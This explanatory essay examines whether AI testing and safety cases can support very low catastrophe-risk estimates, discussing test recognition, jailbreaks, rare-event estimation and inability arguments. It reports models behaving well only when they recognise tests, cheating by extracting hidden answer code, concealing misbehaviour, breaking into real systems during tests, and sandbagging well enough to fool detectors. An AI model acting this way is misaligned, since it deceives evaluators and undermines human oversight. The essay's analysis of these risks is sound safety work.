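Suppose a model recognises nine in ten trials as tests and always behaves well in those. An evaluation that needed 300,000 trials would then need 3 million, because only a tenth would be informative. Even 3 million is optimistic, because that figure holds only if the unrecognised trials are typical. A scenario where a model could seize control of something important is probably harder to make convincing than a routine office task, so the model may be most likely to recognise the trials that matter most.

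A clean test result can slightly raise the probability that a model is hiding dangerous behaviour. Suppose an assessor starts with a 90% chance that a model is safe, a 9% chance that it is dangerous and would show it in the test, and a 1% chance that it is dangerous but would recognise the test and behave well. A clean result rules out the second possibility, so the chance of the third rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 91. If a model of this third kind would cause a catastrophe once in a hundred years of use, the assessor's estimate of the yearly risk is about 1 in 9,100, just above the limit of 1 in 10,000, and more tests of the same kind can't lower it.

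METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reasons similarly about GPT-5.6 Sol, which it assessed in June 2026. It saw the model reason about the evaluation environment, cheat, and conceal misbehaviour. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had caught and reported fairly open misconduct and so would probably catch worse tendencies too. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, since they may have learned to evade detection. To rule that out, testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which they don't get in a traditional evaluation before release.

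### Attackers

Some users will look for failures on purpose. A random query might produce a dangerous answer only once in a billion attempts, but an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it and share it. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported in December 2025 that AISI had found some way to bypass the safeguards of every system it tested. Its experts also looked for universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat a model's safety rules across many kinds of request, and the time they needed to find one had grown from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

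That is an improvement, but hours of expert effort can't be used in the formulas for failure-free testing, which need a failure rate. To get a rate, an assessor would have to estimate how many people will attack the system, how skilled they are, and how long they will persist. Testing the system can't reveal any of this. A successful technique may also spread quickly, so next year's rate could be very different from this year's.

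### What counts as a failure?

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on the scoring. METR summarises a model's ability as a 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same setup. On one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

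| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Under the usual rule, the interval extends to 40 hours, three and a half times the estimate. Counting the cheating as success multiplies the estimate by more than 20. The choice of rule therefore affects the estimate more than sampling error does, and METR considers none of the three figures robust. METR relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, for its view that the model is not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions that relied on its confidential information, though METR says it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review.

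Cheating is common in other tests too. The Decoder reports that five models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs in AISI's cybersecurity evaluations. Suppose that 300,000 safety trials produced no clear failures, but assessors disagreed about whether the behaviour in a tenth of them was harmless. The record would be free of failures only if the assessors counted the disputed trials as successes or excluded them. Excluding them would leave 270,000 trials, which would support a slightly weaker claim, but only if the disputed trials were no more dangerous than the rest.

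Testers can also miss failures. The unsanctioned activity in AISI's test began on 25 July, and the institute discovered it on the 28th, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. No one was watching the evaluation itself for such behaviour as it ran. AISI is now auditing past evaluations for similar activity it missed. If testers notice only half of all failures, a test that finds none must be twice as long to support the same claim. Testers rarely know what proportion they notice.

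### A new version every few months

Test results apply to the version tested, and AI developers replace their models quickly. In December 2026, AISI reported on a simulated company network it had built to be hard to break into. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run, while GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had published its supply-chain results for GPT-6 Astra only about two months earlier.

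Each new version needs its own 30,000 years of failure-free running, unless the developer can show that the changes don't affect safety. A version replaced after three months needs 120,000 times as much exposure in testing as in use, compared with 30,000 times for a version that lasts a year.

A system's abilities can also grow while the model stays the same. AISI found that raising the cap on an agent's computing power changes how difficult a task it can solve. It also said that better supporting software or a human guiding the agent could have improved the results on the simulated network. But the attack was also easier than it would be in practice, because the network had no human defenders and a router error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Since some of these differences overstate the models' abilities and others understate them, an assessor can't correct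 for them simply by adding a margin in one direction.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Even a test that closely resembled real use would usually be too small to contain the rarest failures. Jones and colleagues forecast such failures by extending the trend in a small test's worst queries. They start from the probability p that a query draws a harmful answer. For a specific answer, they can calculate p from the model's output probabilities, so they can measure a chance of one in a million without asking a million times.

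The forecast extends a trend in −ln p, which gets smaller as a harmful answer becomes more likely. In the data, its value for the worst query tends to shrink by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose p is one in a million for the worst query in 100 and one in 10,000 for the worst in 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Another fall of a third gives 6.1 for the worst query in 10,000, which makes p about 1 in 460. One more gives 4.1 for the worst in 100,000, so the forecast is that a deployment of that size will include a query that produces a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts.

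In their misuse experiments, the researchers forecast the worst of up to 90,000 queries. Across all these experiments, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous mistake because it gives a developer false confidence. The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. Those errors were smaller, but the researchers caution that such answers may not reflect how the model behaves in open-ended work.

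All these experiments drew the test queries and the deployment queries from the same source, so the forecasts account for greater scale but not for new uses or attackers who adapt. They also rely on the trend continuing. If a model became dangerous only after a particular signal that never appeared in the test, the measured probabilities might not reveal it.

### Estimates from inside the model

Studying a model's internal workings might reveal such a danger even if no tester could guess the signal. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a kind of scrambled code. Finding an input that produces one particular code is practically impossible, but anyone who understands the calculation can estimate that code's probability by treating the output as random.

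Wu and Hilton tested this idea on a simple event, a small language model picking one particular token (a word or part of a word) as its next output. Their models had one, two or four layers and received random sequences of tokens. To find the true probabilities, they ran 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and type of text, then selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method was allowed only 65,536 runs of the model, so random sampling would usually have missed the event.

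Importance sampling methods make the event more common and then correct for this. If the altered inputs include a certain text a thousand times more often than usual, each event that text triggers counts as a thousandth of an event. This works only if the search finds some text that triggers the event.

Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, estimates the probability that a model will choose a particular token without needing to find an input that makes it do so. It records the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes just before choosing a token, for a sample of ordinary inputs. It splits each set of activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then assumes the parts are fully independent and combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 inputs, this would produce about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The estimated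 probability is the share of combinations that would make the model choose the token.

Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the model's outputs was barely better than guessing the same number every time. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that choosing a single token is unrealistic, because a developer could filter out a forbidden word. The behaviour that worries people would involve long chains of output or interaction with the outside world.

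In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) study the same range of probabilities, again in small models. They note that importance sampling often finds no trigger for the rarest tokens and so estimates their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know. Parulekar and Liu also find that quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate rare events, because its parts can be uncorrelated without being independent.

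Parulekar and Liu's own method works in stages, like the staged searches for overlong answers, but it searches through activations instead of prompts. At each stage it keeps the activations closest to producing the token. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did better than quadratic logit decomposition in the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same in the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because it tended to overestimate. An assessor of catastrophic risk might therefore prefer quadratic logit decomposition even where it is less accurate.

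For a model that answers a billion queries a day, the threshold requires a catastrophe to be about 3.7 million times rarer than the rarest event in either study. The researchers could check their estimates against true probabilities found by sampling. An assessor could not do this at the threshold, because it would require the same impossible test that the estimate was supposed to replace. To accept such an estimate, she would need an argument that the method still works for events that rare, and she would have to consider how likely that argument is to be wrong.

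## How small a probability can a safety case support if the case itself may be wrong?

Developers would normally set out an argument of this kind in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it formally in 1965. A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system, such as that its yearly risk of causing extinction is below one in a million. The developer divides this into smaller claims, perhaps one for each way the system could cause a catastrophe. Each smaller claim needs evidence and an argument that the evidence is enough.

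Suppose a developer claims that an AI model used as a monitor will block nearly all dangerous actions by another model. The evidence is that the monitor caught 999 of the 1,000 dangerous actions that testers planted, and the argument is that real ones would look similar. An assessor looks for doubts that could defeat this argument. Real dangerous actions might be subtler than planted ones, or the monitored model might learn what the monitor overlooks. Either would undermine the claim even though the test result is accurate.

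Feakins and colleagues complain that some safety cases for AI leave out the argument. In one published framework, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests on evidence, with no explanation of why that evidence is enough. They also object that AI researchers concentrate on the moment of release, when a developer can say only that it has looked for problems and found none. Aircraft engineers rely on careful decisions throughout the design as well as on the absence of crashes in testing.

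The probability that a developer claims is also different from an assessor's confidence in the claim. When Britain licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s, the software in its main protection system was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because engineers could make a stronger claim for the simpler backup system. Regulators accepted the weaker figure, and extensive testing later supported it with high confidence. But Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues point out in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that it was unclear how confident the assessors were in either figure, or how confident the regulators needed to be.

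### Adding the chance of a flaw

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use a formula that brings this doubt into the estimate of risk. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The developer's calculation gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The assessor must also estimate how likely the argument is to be flawed, and how likely a catastrophe would be if it is.

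Suppose a developer argues that its system's yearly risk is one in a million. The assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and that the yearly risk would then be 5%. The possibility of a flaw contributes 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.0005, to the overall risk, and the possibility that the argument is sound adds about 0.000001. The total is about 1 in 2,000, five times the threshold. If the developer claimed one in a billion instead, the total would still be about 1 in 2,000.

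A flaw in the safety case could also mean that the developer had overestimated the risk, and Ord and colleagues agree that for moderate probabilities the error could go either way. But if the claimed risk is one in a million, the true risk could be much higher and only slightly lower, so doubt about the case counts mainly against the system.

How likely can a flaw be before a claim of one in a million no longer meets the threshold? It depends on the risk if the argument is flawed:

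| Yearly risk if the argument is flawed | Largest acceptable chance of a flaw |
|---|---|
| 100% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 5% | about 1 in 500 |
| 1% | about 1 in 100 |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 10 |

The risk if the argument is flawed is the hardest number to estimate. A natural starting point is the risk the assessor would have assumed without the safety case. Suppose that is 0.2% per year, the earlier figure based on some AI executives' estimates. A safety case with just under a 5% chance of being flawed could then support a yearly risk below one in ten thousand, and a careful developer might achieve that.

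However, safety arguments may be flawed more often for dangerous systems than for safe ones. A model that hides its intentions will tend to produce reassuring test results, and a developer could use them to build a persuasive but mistaken case. The risk of catastrophe if the argument is flawed would then be higher than the 0.2% she started with.

### How often do arguments go wrong?

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer takes a theory of gravity, uses it to model particular bodies with their positions and speeds, and calculates their paths. The theory and the model need only be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the purpose. The chance that the argument is sound is the chance that the theory is adequate, times the chance that the model is adequate given that theory, times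 the chance that the calculations are correct.

A safety case can be wrong in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to estimate its age at 20 to 40 million years, which was far too low because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was producing more heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant theory, but their model neglected the contribution of one type of lithium. The bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a fisherman. In the Java programming language, a bug in a widely used search routine went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists.

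A safety case for AI would need a theory of how training determines a system's behaviour in new situations, and a risk model that includes every important way the system could cause a catastrophe. AI developers have no theory comparable to the well-tested physics that the bomb designers used, and even those designers left something important out of their model.

Ord and colleagues use retractions of scientific papers as evidence of how common serious flaws are. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most retractions result from honest mistakes, and the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher because journals leave many flawed papers in print. Calculation errors are common even when lives depend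 on the results. Studies of hospitals suggest that staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

These rates are only a rough guide to safety cases. Most of the statistical errors came from rounding or copying, which needn't change a paper's conclusion, and a safety case for a dangerous system should receive more checking than an ordinary paper. But a long argument has more places to go wrong. One safety argument for a particle collider took about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues calculate that a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance overall. If an AI safety case had the same chance of a flaw, and a flaw meant a 5% yearly risk, the total would be about 1 in 6,700, which is above the threshold.

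### The most cautious assessor

Some assessors will refuse to guess how dangerous a system would be if the developer's claim were false. Bishop and colleagues worked out in 2011 what such an assessor can conclude. Suppose the developer claims that the probability of failure is at most y, and the assessor thinks the claim has probability x of being false. In the worst case, the probability of failure is exactly y if the claim is true, and the system is certain to fail if the claim is false. The assessor's overall probability of failure can therefore be as high as y(1 − x) + x, which equals x + y − xy.

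This is Ord and colleagues' formula with the risk if the argument is flawed set to 100%. Here x is the chance that the claim is false, which is slightly different from the chance that the argument is flawed, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

Under the bound, an engineer who is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands can't treat one in 1,000 as certain. Bishop and colleagues had seen engineers reason this way and wanted to know whether it could be justified. With 1% doubt, the worst case is about one failure in 100 demands, however small the claimed probability is. To justify a figure of one in 1,000, the engineer would need 99.91% confidence that the true probability is below one in 10,000.

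For the AI threshold, an assessor would need to be 99.99% confident in the safety case even if the developer claimed zero risk. If the developer claimed a risk of 1 in 100,000, she would need to be 99.991% confident.

This worst case is often too harsh, because a system that is certain to fail would fail the first time anyone used it. Once a system has worked for a while, the assessor can rule out the most extreme possibilities. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, an expert is 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in 2,000 demands. The bound falls from about one in 95 to about one in 1,750 after 50 demands without a failure.

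Experience helps an AI developer much more slowly when it is counted in years. An assessor who is 99% confident that the yearly risk is below 1 in 100,000 would need about 41 failure-free years before her worst-case estimate fell below 1 in 10,000. She would need almost as long, 37 years, even if she were 99% sure that the system was perfectly safe.

The 2011 bound also assumes that a true claim is only just true, so even endless success can't bring the estimate below y. Bishop and colleagues remove this limit by letting the expert give some probability to the system having no faults at all. They think this is reasonable for a simple system whose correctness has been partly proved. It is harder to justify the belief that a system is too complex to be faultless but will almost never fail. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that good engineering practice is evidence that a system might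 be free of faults, not evidence for any particular failure rate. Developers of a large neural network can't easily claim that it is faultless, so they would have to argue that it will almost never fail despite its faults.

Later conservative Bayesian work, such as Salako and Muhammad's, lets assessors state several partial beliefs instead of one. This can produce less pessimistic results, but for claims of ultra-high reliability the results still depend heavily on those beliefs.

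### Would this forbid dropping a pencil?

Some people told Ord and colleagues that their reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, since any argument that this won't destroy the world might be flawed. The three researchers reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two possibilities cancel out.

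The formula also answers this more directly. People have dropped pencils countless times, so the risk from pencils would be tiny even if a particular argument for their safety were flawed. A new AI system has no such record, and researchers have described plausible ways for one to cause extinction. Withholding AI may be dangerous too, for example because AI could help to stop a pandemic, but the mere possibility of a benefit wouldn't cancel the risk without evidence about the benefit's size.

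Ord and colleagues also admit that their own argument could be wrong. They consider a report in which the risk is estimated at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the estimate rises to about one in a million. Even if there is a 90% chance that this adjustment is a mistake and the report's figure should stand, the average is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

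The same doubt would matter more near the limit. In the earlier example, the adjusted risk was 1 in 2,000. If an assessor thought there was a 90% chance that the adjustment was mistaken, her estimate would fall to about 1 in 20,000, which meets the limit. She would have to be very sceptical of the adjustment to reach that estimate. Still, the verdict on a particular system can depend on how far she trusts it.

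### Do two arguments help?

A developer can reduce the chance of a fatal flaw by offering a second argument that would be enough by itself. If each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. If the yearly risk of catastrophe is 5% when both are flawed and one in a million otherwise, the total risk is about 1 in 170,000, well within the threshold. Physicists used this approach for the Large Hadron Collider, giving three successive arguments that any black holes would be harmless.

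But suppose half of the doubt about each argument comes from an assumption they share, such as that the AI system behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test. There is then a 0.5% chance that both arguments fail because the assumption is false. The total risk is about 1 in 4,000, so adding the second argument has only halved it. A third argument with the same assumption would barely help. The developer would do better to test the assumption or find an argument that doesn't need it.

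In the 1990s, a British defence standard already recommended two different lines of argument, but Bishop and colleagues note that it gave no guidance on how much confidence the second one adds. The added confidence is difficult to measure because arguments that look completely different could share an assumption that nobody has noticed.

Independent people can also look for flaws. Ord and colleagues recommend having one team assess the risk objectively while another tries to demonstrate a danger, with each criticising the other's work. They think such methods could often cut the probability of error by several orders of magnitude, but they offer no measurements. Some AI researchers have similarly proposed that assessors read a "risk case" against the system alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the British Ministry of Defence has already reviewed and rejected risk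 cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases.

### What developers claim now

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a structured argument about misalignment, which is a model's pursuit of aims that its developers didn't intend. The argument covers catastrophic harm in general, not only extinction. Anthropic states its main claims in words rather than numbers. For example, it says its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects their behaviour generally.

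Four arguments support this claim. Anthropic calls such misalignment "unlikely" given its experience with earlier models, and "somewhat unlikely" given its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial. It also calls it "somewhat unlikely" that the training of these particular models produced the problem, and "unlikely" given the results of its alignment assessment. To see how much depends on what these words mean, suppose that "unlikely" means 10% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%. If these are the chances that each argument is misleading, and they are independent, the chance that all four arguments are misleading is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1, or about 1 in 1,100. Anthropic also calls it "somewhat likely" that any catastrophic harm from this kind of misalignment would be mitigated. If that means 60%, the chance of misalignment without mitigation is about 1 in 2,800.

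If "unlikely" means 5% and "somewhat unlikely" 20%, the same calculation gives 1 in 25,000, so two reasonable readings of the same words produce results that differ by a factor of nine. None of these figures is Anthropic's, and they are not yearly risks of extinction, since a misaligned model might never cause a catastrophe.

The four lines may not be independent either. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed severe misalignment in them, and the alignment assessment only if it would reveal misalignment in the new models. If the same deception could defeat both, they count as one line of argument, and the first estimate rises from 1 in 2,800 to 1 in 280. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could weaken both lines.

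Anthropic also gives its overall ratings in words. In a report on Claude Opus 4.6, it called the risk that the model's own actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 cites an assessment of "very low" alignment risk for the more capable Claude Fable 5, and reports no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. In August, the company raised one rating from "very low" to "low" after several cybersecurity incidents, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). That rating covers lesser harms, such as a model tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions. Without numbers, nobody can tell whether the change means the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

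Outside reviewers have begun to check these arguments. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the misalignment argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that they questioned the method but agreed that the risk is low. The reviewers call their review relatively lightweight and say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed no conclusions.

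Reviewers who see only the written case can find gaps in its reasoning, but they can't easily discover that evidence is missing. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while collecting material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, which a reviewer relying on the first search could not have known about. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

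OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each case, and that any of them could veto the run. Having more reviewers makes it more likely that someone will spot a mistake, but reviewers who all read the same document depend on the same evidence.

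By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). At each stage, the company asks whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's abilities and access. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that all developers demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly equates "safe enough" with posing no unacceptable risk. An assessor who thought a safety case had a 1% chance of being flawed couldn't tell from any of these standards whether that was too high.

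## Can an argument that the system is unable to cause catastrophe reach the limit?

If a developer can show that its system is unable to do something dangerous, it doesn't have to estimate how often the system would do it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* sketches an inability argument, in which the developer argues that its system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. The developer supports this with evidence that the system stays below a series of red lines for dangerous abilities.

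An inability argument looks like the most promising way to show that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 per year. If a system can't cause extinction, it doesn't matter how many copies the developer runs, how many people attack it, or whether it behaves well only when it recognises a test. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) call inability the simplest and best understood argument, and say developers were largely relying on it at the time. The alternatives are to argue that safeguards would stop the system, or that it could do harm but wouldn't. An inability argument has to hold with every safeguard switched off.

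### From the claim down to the test

Goemans and colleagues' template covers cyberattacks, a much smaller harm than extinction. Its main claim is that releasing the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The supporting claims are that the system wouldn't make attackers more capable of conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, someone with technical skills but no security expertise wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the system can't raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer begins with the easiest attacks, reasoning that a system that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

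Since nobody can try this on real infrastructure, the developer uses capture-the-flag challenges as proxy tasks. The solver must break into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string of text. One set of challenges tests finding weaknesses and another tests exploiting them. To decide what score would be worrying, the developer estimates how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search. It then tests the model on its own, with some human guidance, or as an assistant to people attempting the tasks. If the scores stay below an apprentice's, the developer concludes that the system can't provide the dangerous help.

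That conclusion also requires the right list of attacks, realistic tasks, and testers who drew out everything the model could do. Goemans and colleagues name eight doubts that could defeat the argument. They also assume, without evidence, that some sets of possibilities are complete. For example, they assume that testers could seriously underestimate a model only if the testers didn't try hard enough or the model underperformed on purpose.

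The claim about new kinds of attack can't rest on tests, because nobody can test a model on an attack that nobody has imagined. The developer instead promises to watch for such attacks after release, revise the safety case, and take the system offline if necessary. This is a plan for responding to harm, so it doesn't show that the system is unable to cause it. Such a plan may be reasonable for cybercrime, where people survive the first attack and can react, but it can't support a claim about extinction.

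Goemans and colleagues deliberately avoid a numerical limit because they think linking test scores to a number would suggest a rigour that nobody can yet achieve. However, they recommend further research into giving each claim a probability and working out how much confidence the whole argument deserves.

### Seven components

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) does this for a small part of the template, the plan for new kinds of attack. It expands the plan into a hypothetical claim that the developer could detect such an attack and take the system offline within seven days. That allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the system down. The claim that each step can be done in time has two components, the evidence for it and a side-claim that the evidence is good enough to rely on. The seventh component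 is the claim that the three steps follow one another without delay.

For illustration, the researchers gave the seven components probabilities between 60% and 90% and combined them in two ways. The product method multiplies the probabilities, which gives about 17% confidence in the seven-day claim. The "sum of doubts" method adds up the chances that each component is wrong and subtracts the total from 100%. The doubts add up to 150%, so this method does not guarantee any confidence in the claim.

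Reaching 95% confidence overall would require about 99.3% confidence in each component under both methods. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be extremely difficult, especially for judgements about uncertain future events, and a complete safety case would have far more than seven components.

The AI threshold is more demanding, since an assessor needs 99.8% confidence if she thinks that a flawed safety case would mean a 5% yearly risk, and 99.99% if she assumes the worst. The same arithmetic gives these requirements:

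| Confidence needed overall | In each of 7 components | In each of 70 components |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.3% | 99.93% |
| 99.8% | 99.97% | 99.997% |
| 99.99% | 99.9986% | 99.99986% |

At 99.9986%, each component can have at most a 1 in 70,000 chance of being wrong. One of the seven components is that staff would shut the system down within a day. Barrett and colleagues consider evidence that managers under commercial pressure would ignore the shutdown procedure, and it is hard to see how anyone could put the chance of this happening as low as 1 in 70,000.

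The product method assumes that the components are independent. Barrett and colleagues list the same assumption for the sum of doubts, but that method gives a safe lower bound on overall confidence without it, because the chance that at least one component is wrong cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. If all seven components were always right or wrong together, 99.99% confidence in each would be enough, so dependence could increase the permitted doubt in each component by a factor of seven at most.

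It matters more that every component of the argument must hold. Barrett and colleagues suggest that confidence might improve if several different arguments supported a claim, although a shared flaw would reduce the benefit.

The methods also penalise thoroughness, because splitting one vague step into five careful ones adds components, and each one lowers the result. Bloomfield and Rushby, who devised the approach that Barrett and colleagues used, recommend it mainly for comparing arguments and put little weight on the absolute figures. Many engineers are sceptical of all such methods. In interviews with 19 safety practitioners cited by Barrett and colleagues, 13 had a negative view of quantifying confidence and one had a positive view.

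Barrett and colleagues also estimated how likely each of the eight doubts about the original template was to be justified. They asked 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, and repeated the question until the answers roughly agreed. The estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven of the doubts, and 19% for the eighth, that a model might scheme its way past the testers' fine-tuning. If the doubts were independent, the chance that none was justified would be about 1 in 3,700. A small model's guesses about an unfinished template are weak evidence, and Barrett and colleagues expect more work on the safety case to remove or reduce most of the doubts.

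### What ten failures can rule out

An inability argument usually includes tests in which the model never succeeded. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 made ten attempts and never finished.

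The reasoning behind failure-free testing applies here too, with q as the model's chance of succeeding on each independent attempt. Setting (1 − q)^n to 5% gives the highest success rate that n failures leave open at 95% confidence:

| Attempts without a success | Highest success rate not excluded |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Ten failed test runs can't rule out a 25% success rate. Attackers can also make more attempts than testers do. A model with a 1% success rate would have about a 90% chance of failing all ten test runs, but someone who ran it 300 times would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

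Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, finished the same attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 7% to 65%, which overlaps with the range for Opus 4.6. If the two models were equally capable, there would still be about a one in ten chance that all three successes were Mythos Preview's.

The number of steps completed is more informative, because a model that never gets past the second step is much further from being dangerous than one that regularly gets halfway, even if neither ever finishes. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps and Mythos Preview averaged 22.

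Counting failures alone therefore requires as many trials as failure-free testing does. To need fewer trials, a developer has to explain why the system couldn't succeed, or show that it falls far short.

### Ability that testers missed

A test shows that a model can do at least what it did in the test, but an inability argument needs an upper limit on what the model could do for anyone, with any help.

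Testers limit the computing power a model can use, but they need large computing budgets to see what recent models can do in cybersecurity, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that more computing time raised success rates by up to 25% in AISI's study of seven benchmarks, and that newer models gained disproportionately. In the 32-step attack, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's cap of 100 million tokens, and an attacker could pay to continue past that point.

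A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes an experiment by AISI and the research organisation FAR.AI. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team tried to identify them. Jordan and Joseph, two of the researchers, report that the second team classified only one of the five correctly, whereas guessing by coin toss would have got two or three right on average. According to the paper's abstract, methods that examined only a model's behaviour failed because the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model so well. Methods that examined a model's internal workings were more promising but could also be misled.

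The experiment can't give a detection rate because it had too few models and only one team of detectors. It also tested whether people could spot sandbagging, not whether they could overcome it. A developer who can't tell whether a model is holding back might still get it to perform, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on examples of the task done well). Goemans and colleagues rely on fine-tuning for this, but warn that it can fail if the examples don't suit the model.

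Proxy tasks leave another gap, because a model can fail them for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. Mythos Preview couldn't complete a second AISI simulation, an attack on industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office network that came before them. Its failure therefore revealed little about whether it could attack the control systems. A human attacker might have got it past the office network. The 32-step network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. That helps an inability argument, because a model that fails such an easy test would probably fail against real defences too.

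The template measures skill, so it can also miss an increase in scale. For example, an AI system could let one expert criminal carry out a thousand attacks instead of ten without making anyone more skilled. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a broader measure, which could also cover systems that act without a human attacker.

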